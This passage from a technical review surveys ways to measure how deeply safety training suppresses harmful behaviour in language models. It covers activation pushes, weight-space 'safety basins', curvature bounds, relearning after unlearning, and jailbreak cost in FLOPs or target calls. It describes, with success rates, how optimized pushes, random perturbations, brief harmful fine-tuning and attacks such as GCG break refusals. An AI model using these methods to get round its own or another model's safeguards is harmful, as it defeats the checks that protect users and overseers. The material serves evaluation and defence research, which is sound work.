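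The logarithm keeps a few very large pushes from dominating the result, but it also means the score is not really damage per unit of length. Raising the push in the example from 5 to 10 lowers the score only from 0.67 to 0.50, and a push of 100 still gives 0.26. The logarithm also makes the score depend on the model's scale. If two models behave identically but one has activations ten times as large, the same relative push has length 50 in that model, and the score is 0.31 instead of 0.67. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare scores only between models built from the same original. Longer prompts also lower the score, because ‖δ‖ covers all of a prompt's tokens.

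Very short pushes distort the score most. If the drop of 1.2 came from a push of length 0.05, the LVS would be about 25. The researchers saw scores of up to 25.4 on Llama and 20.5 on Qwen when they pushed the embeddings, before the first layer. They attribute these high scores to the scale of the embeddings and use the score at the middle layer instead.

There, the dissociated models scored 0.56 on Gemma, 0.71 on Llama and 0.22 on Qwen, which is 2.5 to 3.1 times the safe models' scores. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the difference was clear on Gemma and Llama, but on Qwen it could have been due to chance.

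The harmlessness score comes from a reward model, a small language model trained to rate answers, and any error it makes passes into the LVS. The researchers checked it against a separate judge that labels answers as harmful or not. The two mostly agreed, except in the last layers. At layer 35 of Qwen, the LVS was zero although the judge found harmful answers to 25% of requests. The researchers say the reward model misses these cases, but the median alone could also produce a zero, because it is zero whenever a push does no damage on more than half of the prompts.

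A model that is already harmful also scores close to zero, because it has no harmlessness for the push to reduce. On LVS alone, an openly harmful model would look as robust as a very safe one, so an evaluator also has to report the rate of harmful answers without a push.

The starting rate also complicates simpler measures. *Steering Awareness* (2025) applied a push toward compliance to Qwen 2.5 32B and to a copy fine-tuned for another purpose. At the strongest setting, compliance rose from 1% to 13% in the original and from 23% to 49% in the copy. The copy gained more in percentage points (26 against 12), but the original gained more in log-odds (about 2.7 against 1.2). However, the original's starting rate is based on a single compliant answer out of 100. If the behavior counts as restored at 20% compliance, the copy's depth is zero, because it already complied 23% of the time before any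 push.

### Which layers give way

An evaluator who tests one layer may miss a weaker one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied random pushes to every layer of 12 open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. On the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the push succeeded on 41% of requests at the most sensitive layer, and on 96% at at least one layer. For the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 45% and 89%.

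The higher figures are partly due to repetition, since Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and each request got one attempt per layer. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 answers. The rate at the most sensitive layer is less affected, but it is still the highest of 32 and varies with the random direction. It was 42%, 56% and 65% with three random seeds.

The pushes that Gu and colleagues describe as small were 100% of the activation norm, nearly 17 times the relative size of the 6% pushes. The researchers rescaled each push so that its entries had the same average and spread as those of the activation, and two vectors that match in this way have the same length. At right angles to the activation, a push of this size would turn it by 45 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees for a 6% push. The high success rates of random pushes in this study therefore don't conflict with the low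 ones in the experiments on dissociated models.

Using the gradient to aim the push at a harmful answer, without changing its size, raised the success rate at the most sensitive layer from 41% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 74% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Safety-trained models tend to be most sensitive to pushes in their middle layers. Gu and colleagues used a benchmark of requests where pushes had already succeeded, and found that sensitivity peaked at layer 9 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same Llama 3.1 model with random pushes on a single request and found the peak at layer 16, with much weaker effects in late layers. A late push leaves few layers to turn the disturbance into a different answer. The dissociated models are weaker evidence that the middle layers are most sensitive, because their builders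 chose the middle layer.

The layer where pushes succeed most often can change after further training. Gu and colleagues trained models to keep their original answers under pushes at the most fragile layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest success rate fell from 36% to 13%, and the layer where it occurred changed from 14 to 19. An evaluator who retested only layer 14 would have overstated the improvement.

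### Can a large enough push force any output?

If a push can make a model produce any output, a harmful answer under a push is no evidence of what the model had suppressed. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) provides the best support for this objection. It optimized pushes of unlimited size to make models produce strings of randomly chosen tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the activations of just one input token was enough to fix about 119 output tokens exactly. Nobody had suppressed those random strings, so the information in them must have come from the push.

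Limiting the size of the push is only a partial answer, and random pushes help show whether the limit is low enough. In the main test on dissociated models, random pushes of equal length succeeded on at most 12% of requests. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the broken refusals, but a carefully optimized push might still supply the harmful answer itself. The safe models are a better control for this because they faced the same search with the same limit and usually kept refusing, at least on Gemma and Llama. The search also aimed only for a short, agreeable opening, so the model had to supply the rest of the answer, which the judge assessed as a whole.

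A single random push is a weak control if an attacker can try many, so a fair comparison gives random and optimized pushes the same number of attempts. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions on 100 requests. With pushes at 75% of the activation norm, an average of 4.6% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded. If every request had that same chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on about 99% of requests. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey and Seshadhri, 2026) found that repeated random changes to the embeddings eventually produced an unsafe answer to every request in a benchmark, on all six models tested.

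Coherence checks catch pushes that only break the model. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent answers as safe. Under this rule, the success rate on Falcon3 7B peaked at 3% with a push of 75% of the norm, then fell as the answers turned into nonsense. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, at each push size. Llama maintained its accuracy with pushes of up to about 75% of the norm, and Qwen and Falcon with pushes of up to about 50%. An evaluator can use such a test to set the largest push worth trying. Gu and colleagues found that leaving out their rescaling step raised the average perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from about 700 to more than 600,000.

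A push that works across many prompts is less likely to be supplying the content of the answers itself. In Fort's experiments, the number of tokens a push could force was inversely proportional to the number of prompts it had to work on. A push that could force 119 tokens for one prompt could force only about 15 for each of eight. Each forced token took roughly 15 to 25 adjustable numbers, so a single vector of 2,304 numbers could force perhaps 90 to 150 tokens in total. The fixed push on the dissociated Gemma model produced harmful answers of up to 128 tokens each to 23 of 24 requests. One vector could hardly have determined every token of those answers, so most of their content must have come from the model.

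This argument doesn't apply to the optimized pushes, which differed for each request. To rule out that those pushes supply the content, an evaluator would need a control model that never learned the relevant knowledge, such as one of the models pretrained on filtered data. Jiang and colleagues had no such control. Their safe models probably also knew much of the harmful material, since 10 to 25 steps of fine-tuning were enough to make them comply.

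### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues also tested five models released by other developers, to see whether such large weaknesses occur outside the laboratory. Four had safety training, including a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with circuit breaking. The fifth, Dolphin, is a Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned to remove refusals. No openly harmful versions were available for comparison, so the researchers applied a fixed push from each model's average activation on harmful requests toward its average on harmless ones. The table shows compliance with 60 harmful requests.

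| Model | No push | Optimized push | Random control | Fixed push, 6% | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen showed a difference between a directed push and its control that was unlikely to be due to chance. It complied with 8 requests under the random control and 16 under the fixed push, including those 8. Dolphin complied under every condition, so its weakness was open rather than hidden.

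Under a fixed push of the same relative size, the dissociated models complied with more than 80% of requests, and none of the four safety-trained models came close. The researchers therefore present their construction as proof that dissociated models can exist, and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Four safety-trained models are also too few to show that dissociated models are rare.

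The low success rates may also understate how well pushes of this size can work. When 0 of 60 requests succeed, the true rate could still be about 5%, and a different layer or direction might have worked better. On Llama 3 8B, the optimized push did no better than the random one, possibly because the search was too weak to find an effective direction. The gradient-based pushes that succeeded on 82% of requests for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B were as long as the activations themselves. With a threshold of 50%, the suppression depth of such models may therefore be between 6% and 100% of the activation norm. This range is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges.

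## What does the loss landscape around the weights show?

A model usually keeps refusing harmful requests after fairly large random changes to all its weights, but a far smaller change in the right direction can make it comply. Measures based on random changes therefore overstate how deeply a behavior is suppressed. Researchers have checked only a few landscape measures against the results of fine-tuning a model to bring the behavior back. These are a score called VISAGE, checked on two models, and three predictors for unlearned models, based on how far the weights moved, which weights moved, and how much the unlearning disrupted other knowledge.

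An evaluator picks a direction, which is a list with one number for each weight, and adds a small multiple of it to the weights. The evaluator runs the test prompts on the changed model, then moves further in the same direction and tests again. The suppression depth in that direction is the shortest distance at which the behavior reaches the restoration threshold. Like pushing on the activations, this method uses no training examples. But a model with seven billion weights has seven billion independent directions, and an evaluator can try only a few.

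### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open-weight chat models in random directions. To make each direction, they drew a random number for each weight, then rescaled each layer's part of the direction to the length of that layer's weights. A step of 0.1 therefore changes every layer by 10% of its length. Without this rescaling, a layer with large weights would look more robust than one with small weights, because the same step would change it by a smaller fraction. At each step they measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 80 harmful requests.

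The ASR stayed as low as before close to the original weights, then rose almost in a single step beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call this safe region the safety basin, and they found one in all four models.

Their VISAGE score reduces the curve to one number. The safety margin at step size α is 100 − ASR(α), with the ASR in percent, and

VISAGE = the average of 100 − ASR(α) for α between −0.5 and 0.5.

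The range stops at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond that. The researchers average over three random directions, which gave nearly the same result as eight. If the ASR at five evenly spaced points is 90%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 90%, the margins are 10, 90, 100, 90 and 10, and the score is 60.

The published formula also requires the ASR to be below 100%, which seems to exclude any point where every request succeeded. In the example, if the two outer points rose from 90% to 100%, the score would rise to 93, the average of the remaining three, although the model had become less safe. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the average depth of the basin, meaning how safe the model is inside it, and leave a measure of width to future work. Suppression depth corresponds to the basin's width because it is the distance to the edge.

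The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so it would also count nonsense as a success. The researchers report that the models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate (ASR) was high. Near the end of the range, though, some of the apparent compliance may come from models that no longer work.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. An early version of Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt, 86.2 with one optimized for safety, and 20.8 with none. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so 20.8 is the most relevant score for a model with published weights.

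To check VISAGE against real fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues trained two models on small sets of harmful examples, with five passes over each set. Llama 2 7B Chat had a VISAGE score of 85.3, and Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base, had 73.3 (another table in the paper gives 77.4). After training on 10 examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score was slightly safer both times, as the researchers had predicted. But both models have an onset of 10 examples or fewer at a restoration threshold of 50%, so the test shows no difference in depth between them. Two models are also too few to establish that VISAGE scores predict how models respond to fine-tuning.

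### Tracking safety with the score

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later used VISAGE in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* to track how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen in different ways from 15,000. They sorted the examples by gradient size, which indicates how strongly each one would change the weights. They averaged the VISAGE score over 100 random directions instead of three.

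| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen 2.5 7B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower score goes with a higher ASR. This is partly built in, because the score averages over points that include the unchanged weights and their close neighbors, where the ASR is the ordinary one. The researchers also computed each score after fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show whether VISAGE can predict how a model will respond to later training. Scores from different models aren't comparable here, because the researchers set the range of step sizes separately for each model. For example, Llama with a score of 59.3 had an ASR of 4.9%, while Qwen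 with a similar score of 57.0 had an ASR of 12.7%.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used gradients from harmful and harmless text to choose two directions in weight space, then mapped the loss of Llama 3 8B Instruct along them before and after harmless fine-tuning. By a measure that compares curvature patterns, fine-tuning changed the landscape by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it. A simpler explanation is that training on harmless examples has little effect on the model's predictions about harmful text. Either way, harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals but hardly changes the map of the loss on harmful text, so the map would be a poor way to detect the problem.

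### Random directions and the worst one

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was specific to safety, because general ability declined gradually as they moved away from the original weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They attribute the disagreement to scoring, because the curve had a flat floor and a steep edge when they marked each answer right or wrong, but was smooth when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. The flat floor can therefore hide a gradual weakening, although the researchers argue that scoring doesn't fully explain it. When they made small random changes to the weights, Qwen 2.5 7B still refused a request, but in noticeably different words each time.

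Larger models had wider basins. The landscape of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly looked like a basin. The 32-billion-parameter version had a basin nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version.

Chen, Wei and colleagues then searched for the worst direction instead of drawing one at random, keeping the length of the change the same. In that direction the landscape looked like a cliff, and all the abilities they measured, including refusing harmful requests, collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Such a collapse breaks the model and doesn't necessarily restore the suppressed behavior.

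Real fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. The researchers compared Qwen 2.5 7B with fine-tuned versions of it and tested points along the line from the original weights to each version's weights. The landscape toward an official update of the model looked much like the landscape in a random direction. The basin was narrower toward a version fine-tuned on a public set of instructions. Refusals collapsed quickly toward a version trained on harmful examples for ten steps, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. This last case is the relevant one for suppression depth because the model becomes harmful but remains capable.

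The paper also lists how far the weights moved in different kinds of training, measured as the length of the total change.

| Change to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| Random change as large as the basin | 251 |
| To the official update | 152 |
| Back to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on public instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on public instructions, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
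| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

Staying within the basin's radius does not ensure that a model remains safe. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin and should therefore preserve earlier abilities. But fine-tuning on harmful examples also stays well inside, moving the weights by less than a thousandth of the basin's radius. The base model, which has had no instruction or safety training, is also well inside. Moving the weights a distance of 26 toward the base model undoes all of the safety training and the model's ability to hold a conversation, while a random change nearly ten times as long leaves the model mostly intact.

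### A bound from curvature

The gap between random and chosen directions follows from how curvature works. Let L be the model's loss on a safety task, such as preferring safe answers to harmful ones, and let T be the highest loss at which the model still counts as safe. If training has brought the weights to a point where the slope is close to zero, a small move Δ changes the loss to about

L + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

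where H is a table of the curvatures in all directions, called the Hessian. The second term is largest when the move follows the direction with the greatest curvature, c. For a move of length d, the loss is therefore at most about L + ½cd². This stays at or below T as long as

d ≤ √(2(T − L)/c).

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound and calls the distance the bypass boundary. With T − L = 0.5 and curvature c = 100, moves shorter than √(1/100) = 0.1 are safe. With c = 400, the limit is √(1/400) = 0.05, so four times the curvature halves the safe distance.

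For a random direction, the average curvature replaces the largest one. Suppose a model has a million independent directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 0.01. The average curvature is about 0.0101. With T − L = 0.5 again, a typical random move can be √(1/0.0101), or nearly 10 units, long before the loss reaches the limit, but a move in the steepest direction can be only 0.1 units long. An evaluator who tried only random directions would therefore overstate the depth about a hundredfold. Trying a hundred random directions instead of one wouldn't help, because each would almost certainly miss the steep one.

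An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful examples follows the slope of the loss on those examples, so each step moves the weights in the direction that changes the model's behavior on them fastest. That direction may not be exactly the one with the greatest curvature, but it is much closer to the worst case than a random direction is.

The bound applies to every direction, which is necessary for a lower bound on suppression depth. But it relies on a quadratic approximation, which assumes constant curvature throughout the move, and it also assumes a slope of zero. If the slope were 5 in the steepest direction, with c = 100 and T − L = 0.5, the safe distance would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.06. Rescaling the weights without changing any output, as in the defense described earlier, can raise the curvature a millionfold, which shrinks the bound a thousandfold. An absolute distance therefore means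 little unless the evaluator also accounts for the scale of the weights.

Yang and colleagues use the bound to motivate ShaPO, a training method that teaches a model to prefer safe answers even under the worst small change to a selected set of its neurons. They select neurons because, in their tests, changing fewer than 0.5% of them accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

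On Llama 3 8B, the largest curvature was 25.2 in the base model, 15.0 after a standard form of preference training and 6.2 after ShaPO. If T − L were the same in all three, the safe distance after ShaPO would be about twice that of the base model. But L also differs between the models, and nobody has established which value of T corresponds to a given rate of harmful answers. ShaPO did better than the alternatives both on harmful prompts and with mislabeled training data. The researchers didn't try to bring the harmful behavior back by fine-tuning the finished models, so whether lower curvature means deeper suppression remains untested.

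### A guarantee for a model with added noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues prove a bound that needs no quadratic approximation. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. Let σ be the typical size of the noise on each weight, and p the average safety rate of the noisy model. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d in any direction, the average safety rate of the new noisy model is at least

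Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The noise makes this possible because it blends each set of weights with its neighbors. If two sets of weights are close together compared with the noise, their noisy versions are mostly the same models, so their average safety can't differ much.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers use a noise level of σ = 0.003 and a safety rate under that noise of p = 0.9. The guaranteed safety rate is then 83% when the weights move by 0.001, 61% at 0.003 and 2% at 0.01. The shortest fine-tuning run they list moved the weights by 0.071, where the guarantee is practically zero. To guarantee even 50% at that distance, the model would have to stay 90% safe with about 18 times as much noise, but it could no longer write working code with just twice as much.

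The guarantee also covers only the noisy model, and an attacker who has the weights can leave the noise out. The researchers acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. They see the result as a reason to train models with wider basins, which would strengthen the guarantee.

In a small test of that idea, they pretrained a GPT-2-sized model with noise on its weights. After fine-tuning on instructions, its loss on the kind of text used in pretraining rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained normally. Resistance to random noise was associated with less forgetting during harmless training. But neither model had a suppressed behavior to restore, so the experiment didn't directly measure suppression depth.

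### Does moving the weights farther make unlearning last?

Siddiqui and colleagues argued in 2025 that unlearning resists relearning better if it moves the weights farther from the original model. This is plausible because relearning would have to move the weights farther to undo the change. The distance is easy to compute, but it doesn't show on its own whether unlearning changed the right weights. Adding enough random noise would also move the weights far from the original model, but it would make the model useless.

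*Distance Is Not Enough*, the study of relearning under different optimizers described earlier, tested the claim. Chen and colleagues, who are not the team that studied basins, proposed a competing predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap. This gap measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten text and spared those that matter for the retained text.

To compute it, they record how active each weight's input is on the two kinds of text. A weight's importance for the forgotten text is its size times the ratio of its input's activity on forgotten text to that on retained text. For the retained text, they turn the ratio upside down. This gives two lists of importance scores, F and R. They put the squared change in each weight into a third list, D, and compute

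gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and lower the less they match. Take two weights of size 1, the first with an input twice as active on forgotten text as on retained text and the second with the reverse. Then F is (2, 0.5) and R is (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a gap of about 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Changing both equally gives a gap of zero, however large the change.

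The argument for the gap is that fine-tuning can change a weight only when its input is active. If unlearning altered weights that respond only to the forgotten text, training on other text can't change them back. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has the forgotten text, so Chen and colleagues tested that case by fine-tuning the models on both kinds of text. The table gives averages for a three-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the rise in extraction strength, the measure of recovered text in their other tests.

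| Unlearning method | Distance moved | Alignment gap | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.002 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.007 | 0.700 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.257 |
| FRP | 162.3 | 3.738 | 0.102 |

(The gaps must be on a multiplied scale, since a difference between two such cosines can't exceed 1. Only their relative sizes matter.)

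NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but the RMU model recovered more than three times as much. Selective pruning removes neurons that are more active on the forgotten text. It moved the weights over a hundred times as far as NPO, yet the pruned model recovered slightly more than the NPO model.

Across 30 unlearned models of two sizes, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the alignment gap, where −1 would mean that a greater distance or gap always went with less recovery. Because FRP applies the same principle as the gap, the researchers repeated the comparison without it. The correlation then weakened to −0.10 for distance, but only to −0.74 for the gap. They had excluded models that unlearning had ruined, and including those would have made distance look even worse.

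The gap is much less useful for comparing methods that change nearly all the weights a little, such as the first three in the table. Their order is the reverse of what the theory predicts. RMU has the largest gap but recovered the most, while NPO has the smallest gap and recovered the least. The averages for the one-billion-parameter model show the same reversal. This seems inconsistent with the strong overall correlation, which the researchers computed from individual models, not averages. They acknowledge that the gap ranks such methods only coarsely. For now, the gap is better for showing that an edit was selective than for measuring how much fine-tuning the edit will withstand.

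### Disruption as a warning sign

Another predictor is based on what else the model lost during unlearning, rather than on its weights. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) ran unlearning 50 times on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about cyberattacks. In each run, they measured the model's accuracy on these questions when its loss on ordinary text about computing had risen by 0.1%. They continued unlearning past this point, then fine-tuned each model to recover the knowledge.

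Fine-tuning usually reversed the unlearning that happened after the loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning before then. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 60% to 45% when the loss reaches that point, and further unlearning brings it down to 30%. If this pattern holds, fine-tuning will bring accuracy back to 45% at most, which means the last 15 points of apparent progress were only shallow suppression.

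Sondej and Yang suggest that disruptive unlearning damages general knowledge that the unwanted facts share with harmless ones. The weight changes they computed for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France affected the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Later training on related text repairs the shared part, and the unwanted fact returns with it. Their attack fits this explanation because, like Deeb and Roger's, it used different facts from the ones tested. Deeb and Roger let the loss on retained text rise by 5%, which would explain why so much of the knowledge came back.

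The prediction takes little extra work, since a developer can record the loss on ordinary text during unlearning. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, and they don't report testing it on new runs. All 50 runs used variants of one method, which removes common patterns from the activations and gradients before computing each update. The attack also didn't include training on the unlearned facts themselves, which might restore them even if unlearning had disrupted nothing.

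The pruning results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the rule doesn't extend to every method. On the three-billion-parameter model, FRP lowered the general ability score to 0.555, compared with 0.658 for a control never trained on the forgotten text. Despite that much disruption, the FRP model recovered the least. The RMU model recovered the most, and its score of 0.664 showed no visible loss of ability. A 0.1% rise in the loss might easily not show up in a general ability score, so the RMU result may still fit the rule. The FRP result is harder to reconcile with it. Later training may have more trouble repairing zeroed weights than the small, widespread changes other methods make.

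## Can the effort be stated in computation or in bits?

A number of training steps can't be compared directly with the length of a push or a distance between weights. Computation offers a common scale because every attack that runs on a computer uses some, and researchers have already measured jailbreaks this way. Bits measure a different kind of effort, which is how much information an attacker has to supply before the behavior returns. The papers that define such measures test them on ordinary skills like arithmetic and translation, so their use for suppressed behavior still needs testing.

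### Counting operations

In a forward pass, the model uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, so training on L tokens takes about 6NL FLOPs. Because these totals are large, researchers usually give them in TFLOP (10¹² FLOPs).

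Suppose an evaluator wants a model with 3 billion parameters to answer requests it normally refuses. One option is to search for a push on the activations, in ten steps, for each request. If the request and the opening words of the answer come to 150 tokens, the search costs

10 × 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 150 = 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or 27 TFLOP.

The weights stay fixed, so an efficient program could skip about half of each backward pass. Another option is to fine-tune the model for 50 steps on batches of 16 examples of 256 tokens each. That is 204,800 tokens and takes about 3,700 TFLOP. With either method, reading the request and writing a 200-token answer adds about 2 TFLOP.

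The evaluator has to repeat the search for every new request, but pays for the fine-tuning only once.

| Requests answered | Optimized pushes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 TFLOP | 3,700 TFLOP |
| 100 | 2,900 TFLOP | 3,900 TFLOP |
| 1,000 | 29,000 TFLOP | 5,800 TFLOP |

Fine-tuning becomes the method that takes less total computation at 137 requests, so a depth given in FLOPs has to state the number of requests. If adding a fixed vector to the model's activations works, it may take less computation than either method. Averaging the activations over 200 texts of 150 tokens takes only 180 TFLOP, and the evaluator can use the result for every request.

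By the same formula, the 305-million-token biology run by O'Brien and colleagues, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 13 million TFLOP, 3,400 times as much as the invented run. It had only 200 times as many steps (10,000 versus 50), but each step took more computation because the model was larger and each step processed more text.

### Risk plotted against computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the effort of a jailbreak in FLOPs. An attack makes up to ten attempts at each request and stops at the first success. They add up the computation for the target model's answers, any gradients, any helper model and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads every answer. They then raise the limit on attempts from one to ten and plot the share of requests that succeeded against the average computation per request. They call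 this plot a risk-compute curve and summarize it with two numbers.

Compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at the lowest limit where at least half of the requests succeed. If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests, the value is infinite. It measures suppression depth in FLOPs for one attack, with a restoration threshold of 50%.

Average efficiency is the average success rate over the whole curve, divided by the compute spent. If the success rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 80% over 100 TFLOP, it averages 40%, so the average efficiency is 0.4 percentage points per TFLOP. The published formula omits the division by compute, but the published values are per TFLOP. Average efficiency is useful when the depth is censored because an attack never reaches 50% success. For one model in the study, two attacks both fell short of 50%, but one had seven times the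 average efficiency of the other.

The table gives results for two attacks on 200 harmful requests. At each step, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) computes a gradient and tries 128 versions of the text it adds to the request. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made forms. The Tulu 3 models have 8 billion parameters, and one was published after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

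| Model | GCG: TFLOP to 50% | GCG: ASR | Templates: TFLOP to 50% | Templates: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, preference training | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
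| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

Both attacks succeed on every request to the Tulu 3 base model, so their ASRs are equal, but GCG needs 6.4 times as much computation as the other attack to reach 50%. Among the later Tulu 3 models, where the ASR and the computation mostly agree, the one after supervised fine-tuning resists best, and the next two stages undo part of that protection.

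ASR and computation rank Qwen2.5 7B and SafeRL differently. Under GCG, SafeRL has the lower ASR (67% against 73%), which makes it look safer, but it reaches 50% after less than half as much computation. Most of that gap comes from the models' sizes, because each token takes about 1.75 times as much computation on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 4 billion. Dividing the computation by the number of parameters shrinks the gap from 2.1 times to about 1.2 times.

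Size also explains much of the contrast within the Qwen2.5 family. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk under GCG rises 20-fold, but the parameter count rises about 14-fold. The 20-fold figure therefore exaggerates the effect, although the fall in ASR from 99% to 73% supports the researchers' conclusion that larger models resist GCG better.

The template attack's computation rises only 2.8-fold, partly because the judge stays the same size. A 250-token answer from the smallest Qwen model takes about 0.25 TFLOP, so even ten answers would use only 2.5 of the 8.2 TFLOP in the table. The judge must account for the rest, which an attacker could avoid by reading the answers themselves. The stated lengths of the judge's input are also inconsistent with the published totals, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

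SafeRL's results depend heavily on the attack. Its safety training raised the ASR under GCG from 36% to 67%. The researchers' suggested explanation is that the training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike ordinary text. Under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, the original Qwen3 4B resisted better at low budgets, but SafeRL did at higher ones. Even with one attack and one model, the amount of computation needed varied by topic. Under the template attack, reaching a 50% ASR on SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

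Small differences in computation can be noise. On a second set of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 58% against both of the last two Tulu 3 models. The compute to 50% risk was 483 TFLOP for one and 494 TFLOP for the other, each with a margin of error of more than 20 TFLOP, though the researchers describe the difference as notable.

### What a single total hides

An attacker may have plenty of one resource and little of another. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects that a total in FLOPs treats different resources as interchangeable. (This is a different team from the one that built the cheating model.) For example, two attacks might each use 100 TFLOP, but the first does nearly all its computation on a private computer and sends the target model a single request, while the second sends 50. A provider that watches for abuse is much more likely to stop the second. Outsiders also can't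 calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because they don't know how many parameters it has.

He and colleagues therefore give every attack the same number of calls to the target model and count calls to the attacker's own helper model separately. Anyone can count calls to the target, every attack through a provider's interface needs them, and providers limit them. Each independent response counts as one call, even if the provider returns several at once.

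They compared 11 attacks with a limit of 100 calls per request. As in the study by Feng and colleagues, the ranking changed with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, a branching search by a helper model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while random changes to the request succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and the branching search on 91.5%.

Counting calls to the target model separately from calls to the helper model revealed a trade-off. An attack called ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five target models, with only 3.9 target calls per request. But it made many calls to its helper model, which rewrites and checks each request before it reaches the target. None of the attacks that use a helper model made the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate. A set of eight fixed templates, which needs no helper model, succeeded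 on 90.7% of requests.

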